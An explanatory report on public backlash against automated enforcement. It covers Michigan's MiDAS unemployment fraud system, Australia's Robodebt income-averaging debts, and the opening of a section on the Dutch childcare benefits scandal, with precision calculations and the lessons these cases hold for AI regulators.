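# Political backlash against automated enforcement and its lessons for AI regulators

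## How automated enforcement works, errs and meets opposition

Automated enforcement means using software or sensors to detect, select or penalise suspected rule-breaking with little or no human judgement in each case. Speed cameras are the familiar example, but tax agencies also use software to compare returns with bank records, welfare agencies use it to look for overpaid benefits, and American regulators require devices in trucks that log driving time. Governments adopt these systems because checking by hand is slow and expensive, and inspectors can reach only a few of the people or firms that a rule covers.

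Many of these systems have provoked a backlash. Some wrongly accused large numbers of people and ended after court rulings or scandals. Others measured violations quite well, but legislatures banned them, voters got rid of them, or vandals cut them down. This history matters to regulators who hope to use artificial intelligence (AI) to audit companies or monitor continuously for breaches, including breaches of the rules on AI itself.

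### From data to penalty

Enforcement has four steps, and a government can automate each of them separately. An agency collects data about people or firms. It detects a discrepancy, meaning data that does not fit with compliance. It decides that the discrepancy amounts to a broken rule. Then it imposes a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a benefit. Most of the trouble arises between detecting and deciding, because whether a person broke a rule can depend on things the records leave out, such as which week the person worked or whether they meant to mislead anyone.

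Data matching, one of several forms of detection, compares two sets of records about the same person or firm and treats a difference as a sign of error or fraud. If a bank reports that it paid a customer $900 in interest and the customer's tax return shows $200, the tax agency's computer flags the missing $700, so the customer at least knows what to explain.

A risk score is a number a model gives to a case to rank it by how likely it is to involve error or fraud. A welfare office might train a model on past investigations, score every new application from 0 to 100 and send the top 5 percent to investigators. The office flags these applicants because they resemble people whose claims turned out to be wrong. Nobody has yet found a discrepancy in their applications, so they have little to rebut.

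A sensor measures the conduct directly. When a roadside camera records a car at 68 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the remaining doubts are whether the camera was calibrated correctly and who was driving.

### Why a good detector can make mostly wrong accusations

A false positive is a compliant person or firm flagged as non-compliant. A false negative is a violation that the system misses. For the people who receive the letters, the figure that counts is precision, the share of flagged cases that are real violations:

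precision = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false positives)

Suppose an agency checks 100,000 people, 2 percent of whom have broken a rule. Its system catches 95 percent of the violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of the compliant people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Complied | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,800 | 93,200 | 100,000 |

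Of the 6,800 people flagged, 1,900 are violators, so precision is about 28 percent and nearly three in four accusations are wrong. Yet an official could truthfully describe the same system as 95 percent accurate, since it classifies 95,000 of the 100,000 people correctly. Compliant people outnumber violators by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5 percent of them produces more flags than catching 95 percent of violators.

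The general formula shows what an agency can change. If *p* is the share of people who broke the rule, *s* the share of violations caught and *f* the share of compliant people flagged, then:

precision = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Cutting *f* from 5 percent to 1 percent raises precision in the example to 66 percent. Using the same software on a group in which 20 percent have broken the rule raises precision to 83 percent. Conversely, an agency that takes a tool built for suspicious cases and runs it on everybody will make more wrong accusations per correct one, with no change to the code. Low precision is tolerable when a flag only prompts an official to open a file, but ruinous when the flag leads straight to a penalty.

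### MiDAS: fraud findings by default

In Michigan the flag did lead straight to a penalty. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to claimants. The fullest account of how it worked is *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit that claimants brought against officials and contractors. The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, which are fixed chains of if-then rules.

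When an employer's wage records disagreed with a claimant's, MiDAS automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer electronically or 14 days on paper. If a claimant didn't answer, the program found by default that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The program had no way to determine intent. It then sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency seized her tax refunds and then garnished her wages.

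This moved the burden of proof from the agency to the accused. The shift was partly deliberate. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and to remove questionnaire answers that led to findings of no fraud. But CSG had also advised that an examiner review whatever decision the system recommended, and the agency automated the decision instead. Its new questionnaire omitted the facts behind the accusation and the old form's warning that failing to reply would count as fraud.

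Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff, had stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Her former employer said she had quit. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she did not answer. A year later she owed $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She admitted in testimony that she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

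Discrepancies could also come from arithmetic. The plaintiffs' complaint, as described in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2018), said that an "income-spreading" formula averaged a claimant's earnings over a whole quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the other eight weeks, the formula would assign them $500 a week and make those eight reports look false. (Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful welfare debts, relied on a similar method.) The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72 percent of the reversals in one batch of cases to quarterly averaging, which the US Department of Labor had by then disallowed.

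### What the state's review found

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that in August 2017 the agency finished re-examining 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. Reviewers reversed the findings in 85 percent of the 40,195 cases that the computer program had resolved alone, and in 44 percent of the 22,589 cases that the program had started and an investigator had then worked on. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

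A higher figure, 93 percent, is cited more often. It comes from an earlier, partial state review of 22,427 automatic findings, which the Associated Press (2017) reported when the state reassigned the agency's director. The later figure is the better one to use because it covers more cases.

According to the agency, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. So MiDAS detected overpayments better than the reversal rate suggests. But it penalised people for intentional fraud, and if the reviewers were right, about 15 percent of its fraud findings were correct.

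Some claimants had done nothing wrong. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It later conceded that he had been eligible for every payment and had concealed nothing (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022).

The 44 percent reversal rate is almost as informative as the 85 percent rate. Investigators may have received different sorts of cases, so the gap between the two rates does not cleanly measure the effect of human involvement. But the district court noted that staff who made fraud findings could use the same logic trees as the software. If an official must find fraud whenever a form goes unanswered, human review does little to help someone who never saw the form.

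### The response of courts and legislators

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had earlier recommended against the fraud logic trees and that nobody acted on his recommendation. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan cited his testimony in a 2021 ruling in the same suit. In September 2015, a federal Labor Department official wrote to Moffett-Massey that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had searched the federal handbooks and found no such limit. The department formally found a violation that November.

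A separate federal suit was settled in early 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to send fraud notices by post as well as email, tie wages to particular weeks and hold off collecting while an appeal was pending, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

Damages for past harm proved harder to win. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, allowed a due process claim against agency officials to proceed in 2019, but in 2023 it held the last two supervisors immune in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. By then, evidence had shown that the four remaining plaintiffs lost no ongoing benefits, that the agency had sent them notices with a right of appeal, and that it took their money only months or years later. The judges reasoned that no earlier case had made it clear to officials that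 this was unlawful. They left open whether the forms themselves violated the Constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court went further in *Bauserman*, holding by four votes to three that claimants could seek money from the state itself for violations of the Michigan constitution. The main dissent objected that only the legislature may create such a remedy.

The Michigan Legislature had already amended its *Michigan Employment Security Act* in 2016. The amendment bars the agency from finding intentional misrepresentation "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy" and requires an employee or agent to examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was wilful. A package of eight bills in 2017 reduced the usual penalty for a first offence to the amount wrongly obtained and made the agency reconsider cases in which notices had gone to the wrong address, as the Michigan Legislature's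 *Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) Revisions* (2017) explains. The House passed one of the bills 107 to 0, according to MichiganVotes' *2017 House Bill 5165* (2017).

### Citron's case for a different kind of due process

*Technological Due Process*, by the legal scholar Danielle Citron (2008), anticipated much of what went wrong with MiDAS five years before the system went live. Under American administrative law, an agency that decides a case about one person owes that person notice and a chance to be heard, while an agency that makes a general rule must normally let the public take part. Citron argues that automated systems combine these two kinds of decision, because a line of code can settle a policy question and thousands of individual cases at once.

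She argues that the old protections then stop working. A hearing is worth little without meaningful notice, and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. Programmers change rules when they translate them into code, in ways that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review. She also criticises the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, under which courts weigh the person's interest and the risk of error against the government's costs. Working out a system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up over many cases. Paying experts to analyse that logic looks extravagant for one claimant disputing a few thousand dollars, but it would have cost little per case if spread over the roughly 34,000 automatic findings that Michigan reversed.

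Michigan fits this account, except that its rule treating a claimant's silence as proof of intent began as agency policy and had little to do with programming error. The agency's own staff supplied the logic trees, and the software company FAST Enterprises coded them. The rule was still no easier for claimants to see than a programmer's mistake would have been.

Citron proposes an "inquisitorial model of quality control", in which officials look for faults in the system themselves rather than leaving each accused person to prove them. One reply to such arguments is that the state owes people a correct decision, whoever or whatever makes it, and that a human decision is not guaranteed to be correct. The 44 percent reversal rate gives this reply some support, but it is stronger evidence against Michigan's statute than against Citron's proposal, because the statute requires a human to decide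 without requiring anyone to measure how often that person is right.

Human review is also slow when there are many cases. Citing a state audit, Michigan Capitol Confidential, the news outlet of the free-market Mackinac Center think tank, reported that the agency logged 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and early December 2022. It had closed about 73 percent of them by the end of that period, partly by using rules in MiDAS.

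### Who organises

Accuracy only partly explains how these systems fare politically. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups whose members each have a small stake tend not to organise, because every member can benefit without contributing, while small groups whose members each have a large stake organise more easily. Suppose a system recovers $10 million for 5 million taxpayers by collecting $2,000 from each of 5,000 people. Each taxpayer gains $2, too little to prompt a phone call, while each of the 5,000 has lost enough to turn up at a hearing.

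The political scientist James Q. Wilson built on this in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorting policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or diffuse. Enforcement usually has diffuse benefits and concentrated costs. Wilson called the politics of such policies "entrepreneurial" because they tend to pass only when a skilled advocate rouses the public, often after a scandal. The people who bear the costs stay interested after the public loses interest.

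A concentrated loss gives people a reason to organise without giving them the means, as happened with MiDAS. Accused claimants each suffered heavy losses, but they were scattered and out of work, and many learned of the accusation only after the deadline for appeal. Others did much of the organising for them. The Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group in Detroit, joined the federal suit as a plaintiff. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, asked for the state's inquiry and pressed for more after the first results. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then extended its review to cases with staff involvement, which it announced in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). An industry generally already has the means to organise, through a trade association and lawyers who follow every bill.

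### Two kinds of opposition

Some people oppose automated enforcement because it penalises people who broke no rule (opposition to wrongful accusation), and others because it finds violations that used to go unpunished (opposition to detection). The two call for different remedies. Raising precision weakens opposition to wrongful accusation but may well strengthen opposition to detection, since a camera that never errs leaves speeding drivers no grounds for appeal. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask who would still want the system removed if it made no errors.

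By that test, the fight over MiDAS was mostly about wrongful accusation. The reforms kept data matching and fraud penalties, and no legislator defended benefit fraud. The case is mixed, because many claimants really had been overpaid. They objected to being labelled fraudsters and to penalties of up to four times the overpayment. In other cases it is harder to tell whether people object to errors or to detection itself, because they seldom admit to the latter. A driver who regularly speeds, for example, may question the camera's calibration. Opponents' actions after an agency fixes the errors are better evidence of their motives than the reasons they give beforehand.

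Objections about privacy, fairness and revenue can accompany either kind of opposition. Honest and dishonest claimants may both dislike an agency reading their bank records, and ask why it checks them and not richer people. Revenue was also an issue in Michigan, where the unemployment agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service, which cited the legislature's House Fiscal Agency. Growth like that makes people suspect an agency of putting revenue ahead of accuracy. A city that earns millions from speed cameras attracts the same suspicion, even when every ticket is correct.

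## Robodebt: unlawful welfare debts in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The department took people's yearly earnings from tax records, assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight, and on that basis claimed money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former recipients. The assumption was often wrong, because many people on benefits work irregularly. The method was also unlawful, because the Social Security Act 1991 bases a person's benefit on what they actually earned each fortnight.

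Michigan's MiDAS software reportedly averaged income in a similar way, but investigators have documented much more fully what Australian officials knew and when. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Her overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints at length, explains how the scheme worked.

### How the scheme raised a debt

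Officials at Human Services conceived the scheme in late 2014 and early 2015. The conservative government had made debt reduction a priority, and Scott Morrison, the new social services minister and later prime minister, planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The scheme first targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13. The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through reviews of possible overpayments.

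Employers report each worker's pay to the tax office. Human Services compared that figure with the income the person had declared while on benefits. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and told them to go online and explain.

The software averaged a person's income if they did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure. Some people logged on, saw the right employer and annual total, and confirmed both, with no warning that the department would use their answer against them. The software then divided the total evenly across the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often a whole financial year. For any fortnight in which the averaged income was high enough to have reduced the benefit, the department recorded an overpayment.

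The department added a 10 percent penalty, which it called a "recovery fee". It took the money out of current benefits if the person still received any, and otherwise required a repayment plan. It sent debt collectors after people who did not respond and could seize their tax refunds. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight in 2017 even though she had agreed to a payment plan, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

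Human Services had matched its records against tax data for years before this. Holmes listed five ways in which Robodebt differed from the earlier practice:

| | Earlier practice | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Tax data | A reason to open a file | Enough to raise a debt, with no confirmation from employer or recipient |
| Burden of proof | Officers checked the file, contacted the recipient and could demand records from employers | Recipients had to disprove the figure |
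| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic unless the department accepted other evidence |
| Staff | An officer on each review | As little human involvement as possible |
| Period covered | One year at a time | Several past years together, going back about five years |

The department also began reviewing far more cases. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, a rate at which the first 866,857 cases would take 43 weeks instead of 43 years. But Holmes pointed out that the old reviews had probably already recovered most of the money. The department was now applying to everybody a method it had previously kept for the most suspicious cases, which reliably lowers precision.

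The department also had good reason to expect that many people would not respond, because only about 40 percent had made contact in the 2015 pilots. Many of the debts were years old, so letters went to former addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online and save money. Those who did respond needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

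### How averaging produces a false debt

A student might work for the first half of the year, earning A$1,200 in each of 13 fortnights. When the job ends, the student claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The tax office would have a record of A$15,600 in earnings, and the welfare agency would have a record of zero. Both records would be correct because they cover different periods, but the software would flag a discrepancy.

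Averaging spreads the A$15,600 over 26 fortnights, or A$600 in each. In a simplified version of the benefit rules, the first A$150 of fortnightly income is exempt and each further dollar cuts the benefit by 50 cents.

| | 13 fortnights of work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,200 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None, since no benefit was paid | (600 − 150) × 0.5 = A$225 |

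Thirteen fortnights at A$225 make a debt of A$2,925, and the penalty brings it to A$3,217.50. The student owes nothing.

More generally, let *Y* be yearly earnings and *n* the number of fortnights on benefits, and suppose the person earned nothing in those fortnights. Under the same rules, whenever average income is above the exempt A$150:

false debt = *n* × 0.5 × (*Y* ÷ 26 − 150)

The debt therefore grows with what the person earned in the part of the year when they were not claiming benefits. Someone who leaves benefits for a well-paid job gets a larger false debt than someone who leaves for a poorly paid one. Averaging gives the right answer for a person who earns the same wage every fortnight.

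Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Suppose a second student earns A$1,200 in each of 13 fortnights, claims benefits in those same fortnights and declares only A$600 each time. That student has been overpaid by A$3,900. But averaging again gives A$600 a fortnight, which matches what the student declared, so it finds no debt.

### Complaints, and the official reply to them

Problems with the scheme became public within about three months of its full launch. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers, broadcasters and social media carried many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first learned of the debts from a debt collector. One report described a young man's suicide. In December, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), the main body for welfare charities, wrote to the human services minister. It explained that averaging gave wrong results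 and objected to penalties on people the department might never have reached.

Most of this was opposition to wrongful accusation, but some of it would have continued even if the system had been more accurate. In Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*, ACOSS was still asking for a legal time limit on debt recovery, which would protect people who had been overpaid as well as people who had not.

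Holmes thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. Ministers instead attacked the people who complained, insisted that the system had not changed, and presented themselves as recovering taxpayers' money from the undeserving. But Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to fix some of its faults, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people involved in the scheme.

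The pause ended after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in April 2017. The Ombudsman had set out to examine whether the scheme was lawful. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy, and its own lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The department first gave the Ombudsman only a new opinion, written after the outcry, which said averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case for that view. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely explained that Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct the tax figures, when the plan had always included that opportunity.

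The Ombudsman's report criticised the system's technical faults but concluded that it raised accurate debts from the information available. The report left out the question of legal authority. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report against journalists, welfare groups, academics and a Senate committee that had made adverse findings. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his next report too.

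### Why tribunal wins changed nothing and court cases did

People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because several tribunal members held that averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned or that they owed a debt. Human Services then gathered other evidence in those cases, as the tribunal directed, but kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal to the tribunal's higher level would have tested the members' reasoning, but the department did not bring one. First-level decisions were unpublished, so other people could not cite them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which examines how people challenge algorithmic decisions, uses Robodebt to show the weakness of treating individual appeals as protection, because some people overturned their debts while the system stayed in place for the many who never contested theirs.

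In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that income averaging was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

In 2019 Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court instead of using the complaints process at Centrelink, the department's benefits service. She told the Royal Commission that she saw a chance "to prove on a larger scale that it was unlawful". The New Daily (2023) reported that she still did not know how her debt had arisen. In March 2019 government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not establish a debt for somebody with an uneven income like hers. The department could defend averaging and get a ruling, or recalculate her debt to zero and hope that this ended the case. It chose to recalculate, much as it had done after losing in the tribunal.

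But the lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser. In September 2019 he advised that averaged tax data could not support a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period concerned. By then a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, was before the Federal Court. The government settled it and agreed to a declaration by the court that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the government services minister announced that the department would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

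The press had reported the essential problem almost three years earlier. For years, public anger failed to stop the scheme, partly because the government could answer it. Each published story concerned one person, and a minister could call that person's debt a mistake or dispute the facts, while citing the Ombudsman's report to defend the system as a whole. The government had also already counted the savings in its budget. The people affected were scattered and often poor, and ministers were describing them to taxpayers as cheats.

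In the Federal Court, the department could no longer rely on most of its earlier defences. Whether recipients were deserving was no longer at issue. The department had to identify a legal basis for the debt, and could not find one. It could end a case by cancelling the debt, but the next applicant could make the same argument, and a loss would have put every averaged debt in doubt. Litigation seems to have worked largely by forcing officials to consult a lawyer whose answer they could not ignore, which they could have done in 2015.

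Access to evidence is another possible explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a study of legal rights to evidence about algorithms, classes Robodebt among the cases where challengers had full access and obtained a remedy. That description fits the Royal Commission, which obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. But the scheme had already ended by then. In 2019 a litigant who could not tell how the department had calculated her debt could still argue that annual income does not prove fortnightly income.

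Nor was the anger wasted. The Labor Party promised a royal commission in its 2022 election campaign, won, and set one up that August.

### Refunds and settlements

On the day of the minister's announcement, people with averaged debts started a class action. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. The government then promised to refund all repayments of debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and to cancel any unpaid balances. The refunds came to A$746 million for about 381,000 people, and the cancelled debts to A$1.751 billion. The total was well above the A$1.7 billion the government had once hoped to save.

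These sums do not measure how often the scheme was wrong. The government cancelled averaged debts because the method was unlawful, without first working out who had been overpaid, though some people had been. Michigan re-examined its fraud findings one by one and could publish a reversal rate, but Australia has no comparable figure.

The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts the settlement at about A$1.2 billion. That figure includes refunds, cancelled debts and some additional compensation, so it overlaps with the amounts above. A second settlement, of A$548 million, followed in September 2025. ACOSS (2025) welcomed it as further recognition of the harm but complained that, ten years after the scheme began, nobody responsible had been publicly held accountable.

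### Two inquiries, and two views of Scott Morrison

Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Much of her report examines how the scheme got past people who could have stopped it. In February 2015 officials sent Morrison a minute, which he signed, noting advice from Social Services that the plan would need a change in the law. By early March the draft Cabinet proposal no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that legislation was unnecessary and that the department would assess income the same way as before. Holmes did not believe that anyone closely involved thought the plan itself had changed. To approve averaging, Parliament would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and she expected both Parliament and the public would have objected.

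In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, the commission's inspector found that the anti-corruption commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a retired High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals. Deputy commissioner Kylie Kilgour led the resulting investigation, Operation Myrtleford, which heard 39 witnesses in private.

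Kilgour's report, published in March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by two retired officials. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff in 2015 by telling them the revised plan would not use averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services. Kilgour did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions to investigators were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

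The two inquiries reached different conclusions about Morrison. Holmes found that he should have asked why the advice about legislation had reversed between February and March 2015, and that by not asking he allowed Cabinet to be misled. She also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice when a recipient did not respond.

Kilgour thought Morrison had no reason to ask whether the plan was lawful. A finished Cabinet proposal carried the departments' assurance that they had resolved any legal problems, and this was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission. Ministers on the Cabinet committee worked mainly from summaries by the Department of Finance. If Morrison had asked, she reasoned, his department would probably have assured him that the plan was lawful, because its staff believed so by then. She accepted his sworn evidence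 that he had noticed no inconsistency. Her description of how Cabinet worked also relies heavily on his testimony, although she noted that nobody had contradicted it.

The two inquiries disagree partly because they applied different standards. Holmes judged whether Morrison had met a minister's responsibility for what he put before Cabinet, while Kilgour judged whether he had acted dishonestly or in bad faith. A minister can fail to meet that responsibility without doing either. Holmes and Kilgour also read the history differently. Kilgour found that compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort, after a thorough search for better evidence. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, argued that this showed his own evidence had not been untrue. That goes further than the National Anti-Corruption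 Commission did, because Kilgour expressly left open whether anybody had told Morrison about the practice before the proposal went to Cabinet.

### Was automation to blame?

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research by Kereopa-Yorke and others, who attribute Robodebt's failure to a missing layer of governance between the policy and its execution. They say the scheme had no register of data sources, no channel for escalating problems and no published criteria for testing decisions. The paper also cites the legal scholars Van Toorn and Carney, who use the term "algorithmic grey holes" for areas of automated government that are effectively beyond legal remedy.

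The scale of the scheme gives this view some support. No welfare department could have employed enough officers to review 20,000 new cases a week by the old method, and the projected savings depended on not employing them. Officers had looked for payslips first and used average income only rarely, as a last resort. The software skipped the search for payslips, so averaging became the usual method.

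However, staff could apply the rule that made the debts false without a computer. In 2015 Human Services ran a manual version of the programme, in which staff also used tax data to raise debts when people failed to respond. Enough clerks following that rule would have produced the same false debts as the software. The department had used computers to match records for years without Robodebt's results, because an officer investigated each discrepancy before the department claimed a debt. The harm came from automating the decision to raise a debt, as well as the detection of discrepancies, using an unlawful rule.

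In-house lawyers, welfare groups, tribunal members, an academic critic and an outside law firm all identified the legal flaw while Robodebt was being planned or run. Officials ignored some of these warnings and concealed others, so it is also hard to blame the scheme on a lack of channels for raising problems. A register of data sources might have helped outsiders, but the people running the scheme already knew that it used averaging.

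Official dishonesty explains much of how the scheme was approved and why it lasted, but less of why officials proposed it. Both inquiries accepted that two of the staff who developed the plan honestly believed automatic averaging was no different in principle from the older practice of averaging as a last resort. Kilgour attributed Withnell's misconduct partly to his branch's "profound ignorance of social security law", its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, and a rushed timetable. She also quoted Justice Murphy of the Federal Court, who in a 2021 judgment in the class action thought "a stuff-up (even a massive one)" likelier than a conspiracy. He wrote that before the Royal Commission had taken any evidence, and two findings of deliberate deception now count against that explanation.

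The debts were therefore false and unlawful mainly because of the policy, and they continued after the warnings mainly because of dishonesty. Automation made the policy cheap enough to administer for hundreds of thousands of people, but an audit of the code would have found that the software worked as its designers intended. Kilgour believed that with competent independent legal advice in early 2015, the scheme would very likely have gone ahead only with new legislation, if at all.

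### What Australia has and has not enacted

The government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, fully or in principle. Its completed reforms mostly concern officials' conduct. The *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* took effect on 15 February 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. It requires agency heads and their staff to help the Ombudsman and gives the office wider access to agency records, as the Parliament of Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024* (2024) explains. In February 2026 the prime minister's department told Kilgour that it had also implemented the recommendations on legal advice for budget proposals and on how departments respond to the Ombudsman.

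Holmes made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. One was for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and the other was for a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness and usability (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). By early December 2026 Parliament had enacted neither. The government set aside more than A$10 million for the framework and for reviving an administrative watchdog (Brookes, *Robodebt ruins*). A public consultation closed in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 the government was still listing the framework as something it intended to develop (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

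The rules on automated decisions differ from one programme to the next. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of primary legislation with provisions that authorise such decisions, only some of which include safeguards. From 10 December 2026, a general duty will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in decisions that significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions these are. The duty can apply even when a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. Welfare recipients would be able to learn that a program was involved, but the duty would not stop the program from using a bad rule.

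Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to implement both missing recommendations. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill's main parts as disclosure of where agencies use automation, human oversight with power to override high-risk decisions, and a fast right of review. OPAX, a parliamentary tracking site, lists no stage after that day in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

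Chaney's main example was aged care, where for most of a year an assessment tool determined how much home support older people received. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reported that staff could not override results they thought were wrong. In July 2026 opposition parties and independents passed a bill through the Senate to restore human oversight, but the Labor government voted against it, and AAP reported that it would not pass Parliament. The aged care minister promised that the government would introduce its own mechanism, which Chaney says covers only results that are "clearly incorrect".

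Welfare recipients also face automated penalties again. The employment department had suspended some of its most severe penalties for more than two years because of an error-riddled computer system and failures to apply social security policy correctly. Brookes (2026), in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*, reported that the penalties were due to resume in late October 2026. The department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

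## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's later fraud model

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay benefits they had already spent on childcare. The demands could equal a year's salary. Families fell deep into debt, couples divorced, and some parents lost custody of their children. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

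The Dutch tax authority had software that built risk profiles of parents and used nationality to judge risk. But officials also cut off parents in groups, labelled them malicious and reclaimed whole years of benefit over small errors, none of which required a risk model. Journalists still often present the scandal as the work of an algorithm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), for example, traces it to the risk-profiling software.

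### The all-or-nothing rule

Childcare allowance dates from 2005. The Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration pays it in advance. The amount depends on a family's income and childcare costs, and parents pay the rest of the bill, called the personal contribution. According to the House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), until 2011 the department's computers were so inadequate that it sometimes checked claims five years after paying them.

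In 2004, the Council of State, which advises on legislation and is also the highest administrative court, had recommended a hardship clause so that officials could depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the department had so many payments to make that it had to work like a machine.

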